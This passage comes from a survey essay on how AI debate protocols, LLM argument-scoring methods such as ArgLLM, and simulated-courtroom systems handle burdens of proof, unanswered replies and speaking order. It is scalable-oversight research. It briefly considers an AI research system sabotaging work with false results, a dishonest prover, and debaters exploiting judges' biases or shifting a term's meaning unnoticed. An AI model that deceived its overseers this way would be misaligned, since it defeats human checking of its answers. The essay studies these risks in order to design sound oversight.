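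Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, explain why this could be the right default. They consider an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research with false results. For questions without a stable argument, they write, the protocol will "simply return no answer". In practice, the developers would not rely on the prover's answers if its average reward was too low. A rejection therefore leaves the claim unproved but does not show that it is false, as with a default burden in Prakken and Sartor's model.

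This default is safe only if doing without an answer is safe, which may not be true of an urgent security update.

Commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes doubted that the protocol had solved the original problem. Barnes argued that one could always avoid accepting false arguments by ignoring every argument that might hide a flaw, and that the difficulty was recognising the honest ones among them. Barnes also pointed out that the protocol excluded proofs in which every step has to be correct. The corrected definition allows such proofs, but ρ is then as large as the number of steps.

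Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest handling precise arguments separately. A debater could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and leave claims that rest on uncertain evidence to the debate. Stable arguments also exist whenever a claim has enough independent evidence behind it, though somebody still has to judge whether the evidence is independent.

### A limit on sensitivity

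The third protocol, from October 2026, makes instability a reason to lose at once. In Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, one round works like this:

1. The proponent splits the claim into q subclaims and labels each one true or false. A rule agreed in advance, such as a majority vote, has to turn these labels into the proponent's answer, or the proponent loses.
2. The opponent calculates how sensitive the result is to errors in the labels. If the sensitivity exceeds a fixed limit ρ, the proponent loses.
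3. Otherwise, the opponent picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation. That subclaim becomes the next claim.

After d rounds a human judge checks the last subclaim, and the proponent wins if its label is right.

In the paper's example, a claim is true if a majority of the published papers on a topic are correct and support it. The proponent labels two thirds of them as doing so. If the claim is false, at least a sixth of all the papers must have false labels, because the true share is no more than half. The opponent picks a paper at random from the two thirds and has at least a (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4 chance of finding a false label. If the proponent says that only 50 out of 99 papers support the claim, one false label is enough to reverse the result, so the opponent would have to check all 50 to be certain of finding it.

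The same calculation for other numbers of papers, out of 99, shows how quickly a narrow majority becomes hard to check.

| Papers said to support the claim | Fewest false labels if the claim is false | Chance that one random check finds one | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |

With a limit of 4, the proponent needs at least 66 papers. With 65, the sensitivity is 65/16, or just over 4, and the proponent loses even if all 65 labels are correct. The limit works like a standard of proof, since a bare majority makes the claim true but is not enough to win the debate.

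Both sides have a burden here. The proponent must first offer an argument that still holds despite some errors, or lose the debate at once, as with a burden of production. The opponent must then pick a false label, but does not need to know where the false labels are.

### How the opponent chooses what to check

Subclaims may matter to different degrees, so the opponent gives each one a weight tᵢ of at least 0. In every set of subclaims whose labels would change the result if reversed together, the weights must add up to at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight over all subclaims that satisfies this condition. Mathematicians call it fractional block sensitivity, and it equals the smallest ρ for which the argument is ρ-stable.

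The opponent picks subclaim i with probability tᵢ/Σtⱼ. If the proponent's answer is wrong, correcting all the false labels would change the result, so the false labels form one of these sets and have a total weight of at least 1. The chance of picking a false label is therefore at least 1/Σtⱼ, which is at least 1/ρ.

Suppose the proponent argues that an update is safe because its digital signature is valid and at least two of three independent tests passed. The proponent labels all three tests as passed. A false label on the signature is enough to reverse the result, but reversing it through the tests takes two false labels. The best weights are 1 for the signature and 1/2 for each test, which add up to a sensitivity of 2.5, so the opponent checks the signature 40% of the time and each test 20% of the time. The opponent has a 40% chance of picking a false label if the signature is invalid,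 and the same chance if two tests failed.

### The price of depth

To catch a false answer, the opponent has to pick a false label in each of d rounds. The chance of this is at least (1/ρ)^d, so it takes on the order of ρ^d debates to catch one. Checking the full argument would mean looking at q^d subclaims.

| Rounds | Order of debates needed with sensitivity 4 | Final subclaims if each claim splits into 99 |
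|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 99 |
| 3 | 64 | 970,299 |
| 5 | 1,024 | about 9.5 billion |

With five rounds, a dishonest proponent could win 1,023 debates out of 1,024, so a single win is weak evidence for the answer. A single loss is enough to reject it, because an honest proponent with a suitable argument never loses in this model. It would take about 3,070 debates to catch a false answer with a probability of 95%.

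The saving disappears if every subclaim has to be true. The sensitivity then equals the number of subclaims, so five rounds of ten subclaims each would need on the order of 100,000 debates, as many as there are final subclaims to check.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this kind can do much better. If the sensitivity is at least ρ at every split and all the final questions are different, a checker that is right with probability at least 1 − ε needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d human judgements. For 95% reliability with ρ = 4 and d = 5, that is 922. To prove this, they give the checker the whole argument in advance, then construct a second set of human answers that reverses the conclusion but differs only on questions the checker is unlikely to ask.

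This is consistent with the 2024 protocol, in which a person may have to judge only one step, because the bound also counts the human judgements that the opponent predicts for itself. In that protocol, the opponent may have to predict one for every step.

A second debater may be unnecessary if an argument is stable enough for random checks to work. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) objects that debate needs two equally able systems, one of them truthful, and replaces the opponent with spot checks and cryptographic techniques. The method works if the result stays the same when a small fraction ε of the human answers is wrong, and one version needs on the order of 1/ε checks. But it requires the whole computation to be fixed in advance, whereas Li and colleagues let the proponent develop its argument during the debate.

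### What the proofs promise

| | Doubly-efficient debate | Prover-estimator debate | Li and colleagues' protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| If nobody shows a flaw | the computed answer stands | the estimator wins | the proponent wins, unless its argument is too sensitive |
| What the guarantee covers | each suitable question | an average over questions | each suitable question |
| When honesty is the best strategy | whatever the other side does | when the estimator can adapt to the prover | whatever the other side does |

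An average-case guarantee allows the protocol to fail on particular questions as long as honesty is the better strategy on average. A worst-case guarantee applies to each question, although the outcome may still depend on chance. In the 2024 protocol for uncertain human answers, the honest side wins at least three times in five, and repeating the debate improves those odds.

Honesty is a dominant strategy if it is best whatever the other side does. Prover-estimator debate has only a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the prover commits to a strategy first and the estimator then finds the best response. Li and colleagues argue that training reaches dominant strategies more reliably, because a debater need not keep adjusting to its opponent.

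With ρ = 4 and d = 5, the theorem about this equilibrium guarantees correct answers to more than 95% of questions only if stability and the prover's ability to answer the subclaims each fail on no more than about two questions in a million. The estimator's computation also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per split. For ten subclaims, one factor in the bound is about a billion.

### What people have to get right

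All three proofs treat human judgement as a black box. The debaters can predict people's answers and the judge can ask for them, but no one can inspect how people reach them. Li and colleagues think a better protocol would have to relax this assumption, though they find it implausible that anyone could read human judgement like computer code.

The two newer protocols also give each final question a fixed human answer and treat it as correct. If judges made random errors 1% of the time, an honest proponent would lose about 31 of the 3,070 debates in the five-round example. A dishonest one might lose only about three more, so a single loss would no longer prove that the proponent was dishonest. Asking several people each question would help, unless they all made the same mistake.

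Buhl and colleagues expect random errors to even out over training and worry more about shared biases, which a debater could learn to exploit. They also note that a prover in prover-estimator debate might use the same term in different senses in different subclaims, and a judge who sees only the last subclaim would not notice. In an argument about an update, for example, "safe" could mean "passes the vendor's tests" in one subclaim and "has no known security flaws" in another.

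### Tests with trained models

The 2024 paper includes a Lean proof of its main theorem, and Li and colleagues give mathematical proofs, but neither paper involved training debaters. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) report what they call the first complete test of prover-estimator debate with trained language models.

The experiments used small versions of Meta's Llama, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, on questions about long passages of text. A stronger commercial model judged the final subclaims in place of a human. The estimator trained after every batch of debates to bring its probabilities closer to those verdicts, and the prover trained after every fifth batch to earn more reward.

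The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60% during training, and its prover hardly changed. The larger models did not improve steadily either. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave probabilities close to 50%.

Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the rewards in the theory and the way models learn. The theory allows such a mismatch because its proof constructs a good estimator with a procedure that needs the correct answers at every step. The proof therefore shows that a good estimator exists, but not how to train one. However, the experiment cannot determine whether the result came from this mismatch or may instead have come from the weakness of the models. They were far less capable than current systems, the debates were shallow, and none of the tests used arguments with deliberately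 hidden flaws. Guan and Hou say that their results do not refute the protocol.

The evidence for related methods is also limited. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) describes a proof of concept on 50 selected images, in which the verifier could have estimated the answer without an AI prover, using about the same number of checks.

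## Language models that build and score argument graphs

The protocols with proofs narrow a dispute to one point that a person can check. In another approach, a language model writes out the arguments on both sides and a formula computes the verdict. The formula comes from gradual semantics, a family of rules that give each argument a number, usually from 0 to 1, instead of labelling it accepted, rejected or undecided. Somebody has to choose each argument's starting number and the number the claim must reach to pass. These two choices often decide the result when a reply is missing.

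### How ArgLLM scores a claim

Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, introduced ArgLLM, a method for checking whether a claim is true:

1. A language model writes one argument for the claim and one against it. In a deeper version, it then does the same for each of those two arguments, which makes seven arguments including the claim. The model may answer "N/A" if it sees no convincing argument.
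2. The model gives each argument a base score, which is its confidence that the argument is valid. The claim itself starts either with a score from the model or with a neutral 0.5.
3. A formula called DF-QuAD combines the scores. The claim counts as true if its final score is above 0.5.

Let b be an argument's base score, a₁, …, aₘ the final scores of its attackers, and s₁, …, sₙ those of its supporters. The formula first combines each group:

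A = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…(1 − aₘ)

S = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…(1 − sₙ)

A is 0 if there are no attackers, and S is 0 if there are no supporters. The argument's final score is then:

- b − b(A − S) if A ≥ S
- b + (1 − b)(S − A) if S > A

The calculation starts with the arguments at the ends of the graph and works back to the claim. If the scores were independent probabilities, A would be the chance that at least one attack succeeds.

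Freedman and colleagues' opening example is the claim that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain. The supporting argument, that the works were controversial, scores 0.85. The attacking argument, which begins "Without access to precise historical records", scores 0.70. The difference is 0.15, so a claim that started at 0.5 would end at 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.575. The published result is 0.75, which implies a starting score of about 0.71, so most of the final score comes from the model's starting score for the claim. The attacking argument seems to object that evidence is missing, yet it counts for nearly as much as the supporting argument.

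An argument with no attackers or supporters has A = S = 0 and keeps its base score, whereas grounded semantics would accept it outright. In ArgLLM, the formula treats a missing reply the same way whether the model answered "N/A", which resembles a dropped argument, or the graph reached its depth limit, which resembles a cut-off one.

### A weaker last word

Suppose every argument has a base score of 0.5 and the debate is a chain in which each turn attacks the one before. In version A of the software-update dispute, the call log (O2) comes last, so it keeps its score of 0.5. P2, the denial of the call, scores 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. The login objection, O1, scores 0.5 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.375, and P1, the claim that the update is safe, scores 0.5 × (1 − 0.375) = 0.3125.

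The table gives the opening claim's score for chains of different lengths, and for other base scores.

| Turns | Last speaker | All base scores 0.5 | All base scores 0.9 | All base scores 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | proponent | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 2 | opponent | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 3 | proponent | 0.375 | 0.819 | 1 |
| 4 | opponent | 0.3125 | 0.163 | 0 |
| very many | either | close to 1/3 | close to 0.474 | still 1 or 0 |

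With base scores of 0.5, the score after n turns is 1/3 + (1/6)(−1/2)ⁿ⁻¹. The nth turn changes it by only 1/2ⁿ, so the last turn matters less as the debate gets longer. But the score stays below 0.5 after the opponent's first reply, so with a pass mark of 0.5 the opponent wins every chain of two or more turns, whoever speaks last.

Base scores of 1 reproduce the odd-even pattern of grounded semantics, and scores of 0.9 nearly do. With scores of 0.9 and a pass mark of 0.5, the last speaker wins every chain of up to 28 turns, and the opponent wins every longer one. Language models do give scores this high. In another of Freedman and colleagues' examples, a model gave an attacking argument a score of 0.9, and ArgLLM wrongly classified the claim as false. Lowering that score to 0.5 corrected the verdict.

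### Refuting every objection is not enough

In version B, the proponent answers the login objection O1 with P2 but does not answer O3, the objection that the update removes an encryption check. With base scores of 0.5, P2 and O3 keep 0.5, and O1 falls to 0.25. The two objections combine to A = 1 − 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625, so P1's score is 0.5 × (1 − 0.625) = 0.1875.

P2 raises P1's score under the formula, though it makes no difference under grounded semantics. Without P2, P1 would have scored only 0.125. If the proponent had also answered O3, P1 would have scored 0.281. Grounded semantics would then accept P1, because every objection would have been refuted, but P1 would still fall short of a pass mark of 0.5. Further refutations could bring the score closer to 0.5 but never above it.

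The proponent needs an argument in favour of the update, such as a test report. If nobody answers that argument and it too has a base score of 0.5, P1 rises to 0.5625 in version A and passes. In version B, P1 reaches only 0.4375, so the proponent needs a second supporting argument for it to pass.

DF-QuAD gives both sides a reason to produce more arguments. Freedman and colleagues prove that, under this formula, adding an argument on one side of a claim never moves the claim's score towards the other side. Ten unanswered objections scoring 0.2 each would have a combined attack strength of 0.89 and reduce a claim's score from 0.5 to about 0.05. In Carneades, the ten objections would count for no more than one. ArgLLM limits the problem by requesting one supporter and one attacker for every argument, but a judge who applied DF-QuAD to a real transcript would reward spreading.

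### The pass mark as a burden of proof

With the same chains and base scores of 0.5, changing the pass mark can change the winner. The proponent wins every chain if the pass mark is 0.2, but the last speaker wins if it is 1/3, as under grounded semantics. Changing the claim's base score has a similar effect. If P1 started at 0.8 in version A and the other arguments at 0.5, P1 would end at 0.8 × (1 − 0.375) = 0.5, which is exactly ArgLLM's pass mark.

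The starting score and the pass mark therefore act as a burden of proof, although researchers rarely call them one. Freedman and colleagues say they chose 0.5, without tuning it, because it suited the task and was easy to test. A starting score of 0.5 is neutral in one sense, because the formula treats a claim and its opposite symmetrically. If a claim scores 0.1875, its opposite scores 0.8125 on the same arguments. But a claim passes in ArgLLM only if its score is above 0.5, so a proponent who only answers objections is bound to lose, and an undisputed opening claim that starts at 0.5 fails if it has no support.

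Han and colleagues' debate method instead counts a claim as true if its score is at least 0.5. If "the update is safe" and "the update is not safe" both scored exactly 0.5, ArgLLM would classify both as false, while Han and colleagues' method would classify both as true. Neither method has a separate verdict for claims that nobody has established.

It would be clearer if the starting score represented what the judge believes before hearing the arguments and the pass mark reflected how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Suppose that installing an unsafe update would do four times as much harm as not installing a safe one. The user should then install the update only if the probability that it is safe is above 4/5. But DF-QuAD scores are not probabilities of this kind, because the formula does not ensure that claims with a score of 0.8 are true 80% of the time. Somebody would have to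 compare the scores with known answers before using them this way.

Freedman and colleagues' experiments suggest that the starting score strongly affects accuracy. On 500 claims from medical examinations, half of them true, GPT-4o was right 85% of the time when asked directly. ArgLLM with one level of arguments was right 83% of the time when the model supplied the claim's starting score, but 74% when the claim started at 0.5. Most of the other models, all now old, also did better with their own starting scores than with 0.5.

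### Six sets of real debates

Han and colleagues tested newer models in November 2026. In their debate method, Qnt-Arg, a language model reads the transcript and writes an argument from each selected speaker's point of view. At a second level, it writes one supporting and one attacking argument per speaker, each aimed at an argument from the first level. The model may add reasons that the speaker never gave, which a debating judge would call intervention.

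Qnt-Arg also gives each arrow a weight and multiplies the attacker's or supporter's score by it. In version B, for example, O3's claim that the update removes an encryption check might deserve a score of 0.9, but the arrow from O3 to P1 might deserve a weight of only 0.2 because the check was obsolete. O3 would then count as an attack of 0.18, so an unanswered argument can be true and still only slightly lower the score of the claim it attacks.

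The claim's starting score comes from a decision model, which scores fixed answer options and writes no text. The test had 2,186 yes-or-no questions about who won formal debates, whether a reply changed an internet user's mind, which side won in the US Supreme Court, and what Wikipedia editors decided about deleting articles. Han and colleagues removed explicit statements of the results from the transcripts.

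| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Language model alone | 74.38% |
| Decision model alone | 76.99% |
| ArgLLM, two levels of arguments | 64.64% |
| Qnt-Arg, two levels of arguments | 78.41% |
| Qnt-Arg with the claim starting at 0.5 | 74.75% |
| Qnt-Arg with the claim starting at 0.5 and no separate arrow weights | 72.37% |

Qnt-Arg did best overall, but it beat the decision model that supplied its starting scores by only 1.42 percentage points. When the claim's starting score was 0.5, Qnt-Arg was barely better than the language model alone. ArgLLM also started the claim at 0.5, had no separate arrow weights, and scored about 65% at either depth. Under the same conditions, Qnt-Arg scored almost eight points higher than ArgLLM, so building the arguments around what the speakers said seems to help.

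The arguments helped most when the decision model was unsure. When its confidence was at least 0.8, the arguments corrected 25 wrong answers but introduced 33 new ones. This supports using arguments mainly to settle doubtful cases.

In a debate about performance-enhancing drugs in sport, the side in favour won by gaining more audience support. The decision model scored that outcome at only 0.385. Qnt-Arg raised the score to 0.526, just over the pass mark, but it would have reached only 0.492 without two rebuttals that the language model wrote at the second level. The method stops at that level, so no argument could answer them. The correct verdict therefore depended on unanswered rebuttals that the speakers may not have made.

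These questions are all about what an audience, a court or a group of editors decided, so they test how well a method predicts human verdicts. This may differ from how well it identifies true claims.

### Labels for conflicting evidence

Qlt-Arg is a method by Han and colleagues for checking claims against retrieved documents. When two items contradict each other, the more credible one defeats the other. If they are equally credible, both can remain accepted.

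One question was whether a very spicy pepper had burned a hole through a man's oesophagus. According to a report's headline, it had, but the report's text attributed the hole to violent vomiting. A decision model gave the text a credibility of 0.62 and the headline 0.40, so the text defeated the headline and the language model answered correctly.

The labels often carry no information because grounded semantics accepts every retrieved item. With ten items per question, this happened in 73% of cases on one dataset, 82% on another and 94% on the third. On the first dataset, the language model was right 78.23% of the time with neither labels nor credibility scores, 76.72% with the labels alone, and 80.33% with both. An accepted label may therefore mislead a model that is not shown why the item was accepted.

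### Can models do the scoring themselves?

Han and colleagues also gave a language model the finished argument graph, with all its scores, and asked it for the verdict. The model was right 75.07% of the time, compared with 78.41% for the formula.

Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (*Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, 2025) studied whether models reach similar results without seeing a graph. They turned argument graphs from an online debate encyclopedia and from the play *Twelve Angry Men* into plain dialogues, and asked four models to rank the arguments by strength. They compared these rankings with those from QuAD, a close relative of DF-QuAD, with every base score set to 0.5. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, the best prompting method averaged 0.46 on the encyclopedia debates and 0.35 on the play. Simple instructions gave 0.11 on both. Agreement was generally lower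 for the longer acts of the play.

The four models, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Command R+ and Llama 3 70B, all date from 2024. The low agreement is also not clear evidence of bad judgement. With equal base scores, the formula ignores the content of the arguments, so a model that correctly ranked a weak but unanswered argument near the bottom would differ from the formula.

Newer models can do much better when the rules are explicit. *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 1,440 formal problems, most of them under grounded semantics. The best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, solved 82.4% completely, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 45%. The tests did not include Claude or OpenAI's proprietary models. When models had to determine the status of several claims, their mistakes tended to involve long derivations and undecided claims, which a burden of persuasion is meant to settle.

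Deveci and colleagues then trained a small model on such problems. Its success rate at changing a graph to produce a required result, for example by attacking an accepted claim, rose from 24.4% to 80%. Its success rate at analysing a given graph rose only from 16.4% to 26.6%. This kind of training could therefore make a model better at debating than at judging. Software can compute the labels exactly, so a judge needs the language model mainly to draw the graph and assess the arguments.

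### Burdens in simulated courtrooms

*Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) argues that an AI system that decides legal cases has to recognise when a fact is unproven and know which party bears the consequences. No courtroom-style system from 2025 or 2026 appears to do this with an explicit formal rule. Several assign the roles of judge and opposing parties without saying who loses a tie:

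- In *L-MAD* (2026), one lawyer has to prove that a legal conclusion follows from the Japanese Civil Code, and the other has to prove that it does not. The judge's instructions are to be impartial, which doesn't help if neither lawyer succeeds.
- Steging, van Leeuwen and Zbiegień (2026), in *Investigating Multi-Agent Deliberation in Law*, have a plaintiff argue for "yes", a defendant for "no", and the plaintiff reply. The defendant cannot answer that reply, and the method as described has no rule to compensate. Its average results were close to those of a single model.
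- Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models*, let the judge order more debate on unresolved issues, and both parties make final statements. This gives the parties a better chance to reply, but the described procedure does not specify what happens to an issue that remains unresolved.

Some researchers put such rules in the instructions. The criteria in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) treat dropped arguments as conceded and discount final-speech replies to early arguments. Both rules are close to policy debate conventions.

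The most direct attempt to impose a burden of proof comes from criminal law. *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Jeong and Lee, 2026) divides a case into three questions: whether the act was an offence, whether it was justified, and whether the accused was responsible. At each stage, a model acting as judge gives a provisional opinion, a second copy acting as defence lawyer looks for reasonable doubt, and the judge reconsiders. An acquittal at any stage ends the case. Jeong and Lee say that the lawyer "actively shifts the burden of proof", but the shift comes from the lawyer's instructions and from the defence always speaking last, with no prosecutor to reply.

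The system was tested on 3,412 judgments from South Korean criminal courts. The table compares it with a baseline that has the same three stages but no lawyer.

| Model | Innocent people found guilty, without and with the lawyer | Guilty people acquitted, without and with the lawyer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 84.5% → 16.7% | 10.0% → 31.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 90.2% → 29.9% | 1.2% → 36.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.7% → 46.4% | 45.1% → 19.1% |

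For Qwen and Gemma, the lawyer had the intended effect but also led to more wrongful acquittals. For Llama, it led to more wrongful convictions. A softer version of the lawyer's instructions raised Qwen's rate of wrongful convictions from 16.7% to 58.8%. Jeong and Lee present changing the instructions as a way to adjust the balance between the two errors, which makes it somewhat like a standard of proof. But raising a formula's pass mark can never make it accept more claims, while the effect of a prompt has to be measured separately for each model.

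*CAF-Gen* (Baba and Chudziak, 2026) comes closer to formally allocating the burden of proof, though it does not judge debates. A language model converted 402 persuasive essays into Carneades graphs, choosing a premise type and a standard of proof for each statement. A second copy of the model reviewed the graphs and eventually accepted 91.3% of them, but there are no reference answers for checking the premise types and standards. About a third of the support and attack relations in the accepted graphs were absent from the human annotations, and a single extra attack can reverse a verdict.

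Even an explicit burden of persuasion would fail if the judge did not recognise that an issue was in doubt. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave models evidence for and against each claim, with instructions that explained when to answer "conflicting" and included three examples of that answer. Four recent models still chose a side on 21% to 48% of the 150 claims that the dataset labels as conflicting, although nobody has independently checked those labels. When Xu asked two of the models separately whether the evidence pointed both ways, they said yes for about two thirds of the claims on which they had chosen a side.

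This suggests asking the model only whether the evidence conflicts and having software apply the burden of proof. Xu found that when the models broke the decision into parts themselves, they chose a side less often, but partly because they began to mistake one-sided evidence for conflicting evidence. If the proponent bears the burden of persuasion, that mistake would make a well-supported claim lose.

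## Experiments on speaking order and missing replies

In many AI debates, the judge reads the transcript and picks a side, with no argument graph and no burden of proof. The judge then decides how much an unanswered argument counts. In a recent experiment with human judges, speaking first seemed to be an advantage, whereas grounded semantics favours whoever speaks last in a chain of replies.

### People and the first speaker

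In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to each judge one debate about a detective story. Two language models accused different suspects, one of whom was guilty. Over six turns, each side described the case, then made its accusation, then rebutted the other side's. People identified the culprit 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second.

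The study was mainly about rhetorical tricks, which one side used in most of the debates. The tricks moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, much less than the 22-point difference between the two speaking orders. Among the 72 people who judged debates without tricks, the difference between speaking orders was 43 points (75% against 32%).

A missing reply cannot explain these results. Each side had one rebuttal, which the models wrote in response to a fixed summary of the other side's accusation, so the last speaker did not answer the previous rebuttal. In an argument graph, both rebuttals would be unanswered, so grounded semantics would accept them and reject both accusations.

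The evidence that order caused the difference is weaker than the published significance test (p < 0.001) indicates, because there were only four stories and the same side always spoke first in a given story. Liu and colleagues consider the design balanced because the first speaker was right in two stories and wrong in the other two. But the results would look the same if the two where the first speaker was right were easier to judge. Even if order had no effect, one of the six possible arrangements would put the correct side first in both of the easiest stories. The test does not account for this.

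The stories come from a website where readers vote on which suspects are guilty, and those votes give a rough measure of difficulty. For each debate, the table shows what share of the guilty votes against the two suspects went to the culprit. The human figures cover the 242 people whose written explanations the researchers analysed.

| Story | Correct side spoke | Website votes for the culprit | People right | Models right |
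|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing quarterback | first | 84% | 72% | 51% |
| Stolen trophy | second | 86% | 51% | 71% |
| Diamond necklace | first | 53% | 66% | 34% |
| Missing briefcase | second | 58% | 29% | 56% |

The quarterback and trophy stories were about equally easy for website readers, and the necklace and briefcase stories were about equally hard. Judges did better when the correct side spoke first, by 21 points in the easy pair and 37 points in the hard pair. This supports a real order effect, although website readers had the whole story and the judges had only what the debaters told them.

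The last column shows how six language models judged the same debates. They did worse by 20 and 22 points when the correct side spoke first. Over all the debates, people chose the first speaker 61% of the time, while the models chose the second speaker 60% of the time. Liu and colleagues did not analyse the model verdicts by speaking order. They had used those verdicts to select the debates with tricks, so this comparison is not an independent test. The two Gemini models chose the first speaker more often, but the four models from Anthropic and OpenAI chose the second more often.

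People may have interpreted the later evidence in light of the first account they read, and some models may give more weight to recent text. Both would be effects of attention or memory, but the study tested neither explanation. More experience of judging or taking part in debates did not make people more accurate.

### An extra reply for the second speaker

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), the second speaker got one more reply than the first. Four language models debated 145 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion in pairs, with three turns each. The judge was Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. It was told to decide which side was more convincing and was given no rule about unanswered arguments.

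The experiment compared sequential and simultaneous debates. In a sequential debate, the second debater reads the first debater's latest turn before replying. In a simultaneous debate, neither debater sees what the other is writing in that round, as in OpenAI's later rules.

| Format and debater | Opposing turns the debater can answer | Own turns the other side cannot answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential, first | 2 of 3 | none |
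| Sequential, second | 3 of 3 | the last |
| Simultaneous, either | 2 of 3 | the last |

Most earlier experiments used the simultaneous format, including *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* by Khan and colleagues (2024).

In the sequential format, the second debater won significantly more than half the debates in five of the six pairs of models. Each pair held 290 debates, so about 162 wins would be enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. Carro and colleagues had expected the second debater to have an advantage, because that debater has an additional chance to attack and makes the last argument.

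However, the first debater may have had another disadvantage. In the sequential debates, it chose a position to defend and the second debater got the other. Before choosing, the first debater read a description of a judge whose opinions conflicted with its own, and it often picked the position that this judge would like. The real judge never received the description and had instructions to be objective. The first debater therefore often defended a position it did not favour to a judge with no particular reason to favour it. The study also found that models were less persuasive when they argued against their own opinions.

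The judge's own opinions could have made this worse. On average, the judge chose the same position in about 86% of the sequential debates on a given question, whichever model defended it. If it usually agreed with the debaters' original opinions, the second debater would have won many debates just by getting the more popular position. Carro and colleagues repeated each debate with the other model speaking first, but that model also chose its position. A sequential debate with assigned positions would separate the effect of speaking last from the effect of this choice.

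The human judges in Liu and colleagues' experiment and the model judge in this one thus seem to favour opposite speakers. The extra reply is one possible reason. The kind of judge may also matter, since most of the models that judged the detective debates preferred the second speaker even without an extra reply. The questions differed too. Unlike the detective stories, the moral dilemmas had no correct answers, so Carro and colleagues could show that order affected verdicts but not that it made them less accurate.

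A rule that discounts arguments in the last turn could correct a model judge that overrates the last speaker. But with people like those in the detective experiment, it would add to the first speaker's existing advantage.

### The same arguments in a different order

Sanayei and colleagues, who compared models' rankings of arguments with a formula's, also tested the effect of order. They put each debate's arguments into five random orders that respected the links between them, and asked Llama 3 70B to rank them again. No argument gained or lost a reply, so the formula's ranking stayed the same.

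The model's rankings generally moved further from the formula's. Under the prompting method that had worked best overall, agreement (1 for identical rankings) fell from 0.45 to 0.34 on the encyclopedia debates and from 0.35 to 0.17 on *Twelve Angry Men*. Sanayei and colleagues think the model relied on the natural flow of the conversation to connect related arguments. A burden of proof would not fix this problem of attention and context. A judge that misses the connection between an objection and its answer may wrongly treat the objection as dropped.

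In the encyclopedia debates in their original order, agreement between the model judges and the formula was highest for arguments in the second quarter of the debate, not for the latest arguments.

Speaking order can also change what the debaters write, because each response depends on the earlier ones. *When Order Matters* (2026) reports a first-speaker bias in debates where models respond to one another in turn. The experiment reversed the speaking order but kept the same models, questions and rules.

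More turns may weaken the effect of speaking order. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), a neutral, a Republican and a Democratic agent debated in all six possible orders. On abortion, climate change and gun violence, the agents' attitudes early in the debate leaned towards whichever party's agent had spoken first. By the concluding remarks, it made little difference whether a partisan or the neutral agent had opened. However, the study measured the debaters' attitudes, and the opening may influence an outside judge for longer.

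### Telling the judge about dropped arguments

The model judges in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* had to assess how strong each dropped argument would have been if the other side had replied to it. They then had to decide whether the lack of a reply seriously weakened the side that dropped the argument, and explain why.

This is close to the British Parliamentary rule, under which a weak argument stays weak even if nobody answers it. The debaters' instructions were stricter and treated dropped arguments as conceded, so they had a reason to answer every point, even those the judge might have considered too weak to matter.

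The judge also had to hold both sides to the same standard of proof and could not declare a tie. Without a burden of persuasion, a judge who found the arguments evenly balanced had no rule for choosing a winner.

The opposition won 43 of the 60 debates, or 71.7%. Both sides wrote their speeches without seeing the other side's speech from the same round, so the opposition had no extra chance to reply. It may have benefited from its place in the transcript, since the judge's instructions list its speech after the proposition's in every round. Or the judges may have put an unstated burden of proof on the side that wanted a change, despite being told to treat both sides alike. Most of the motions called for new rules, such as a limit on individual voting rights in large social media companies. The published results cannot distinguish these explanations.

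The verdicts were also inconsistent. Three models judged each debate twice, and all six verdicts agreed in only 23 of the 60 debates. In seven debates, the verdicts split three to three. The researchers considered the verdicts too unreliable to use in their main findings, which were about the debaters' overconfidence.

These results do not show whether the judges followed the instructions on dropped arguments. One test would be to mark the dropped arguments in each transcript and check whether the judges found them and weighed them as instructed. Another would be to have the same debates judged with and without the instructions. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done either. The instructions may not work, since Jeong and Lee's defence-lawyer prompts had opposite effects on different models.

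### How to test a single missing reply

There also appears to be no recent experiment that removes one reply and keeps the rest of the debate the same. *Debate-to-Detect* (2025) describes a test on 200 real and fake news items that compares the judge's scores before and after a change of speaking order. Such a test can show that order matters, but it can't isolate the effect of a missing reply, because changing the order affects both who has the last word and what the judge reads first.

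A more direct test could use version A of the software-update dispute, in which the opponent's last argument, O2, cites the call log. Each judge would read the same four turns, followed by one of three endings.

| Ending | What happens to O2 | P1, "the update is safe", under grounded semantics |
|---|---|---|
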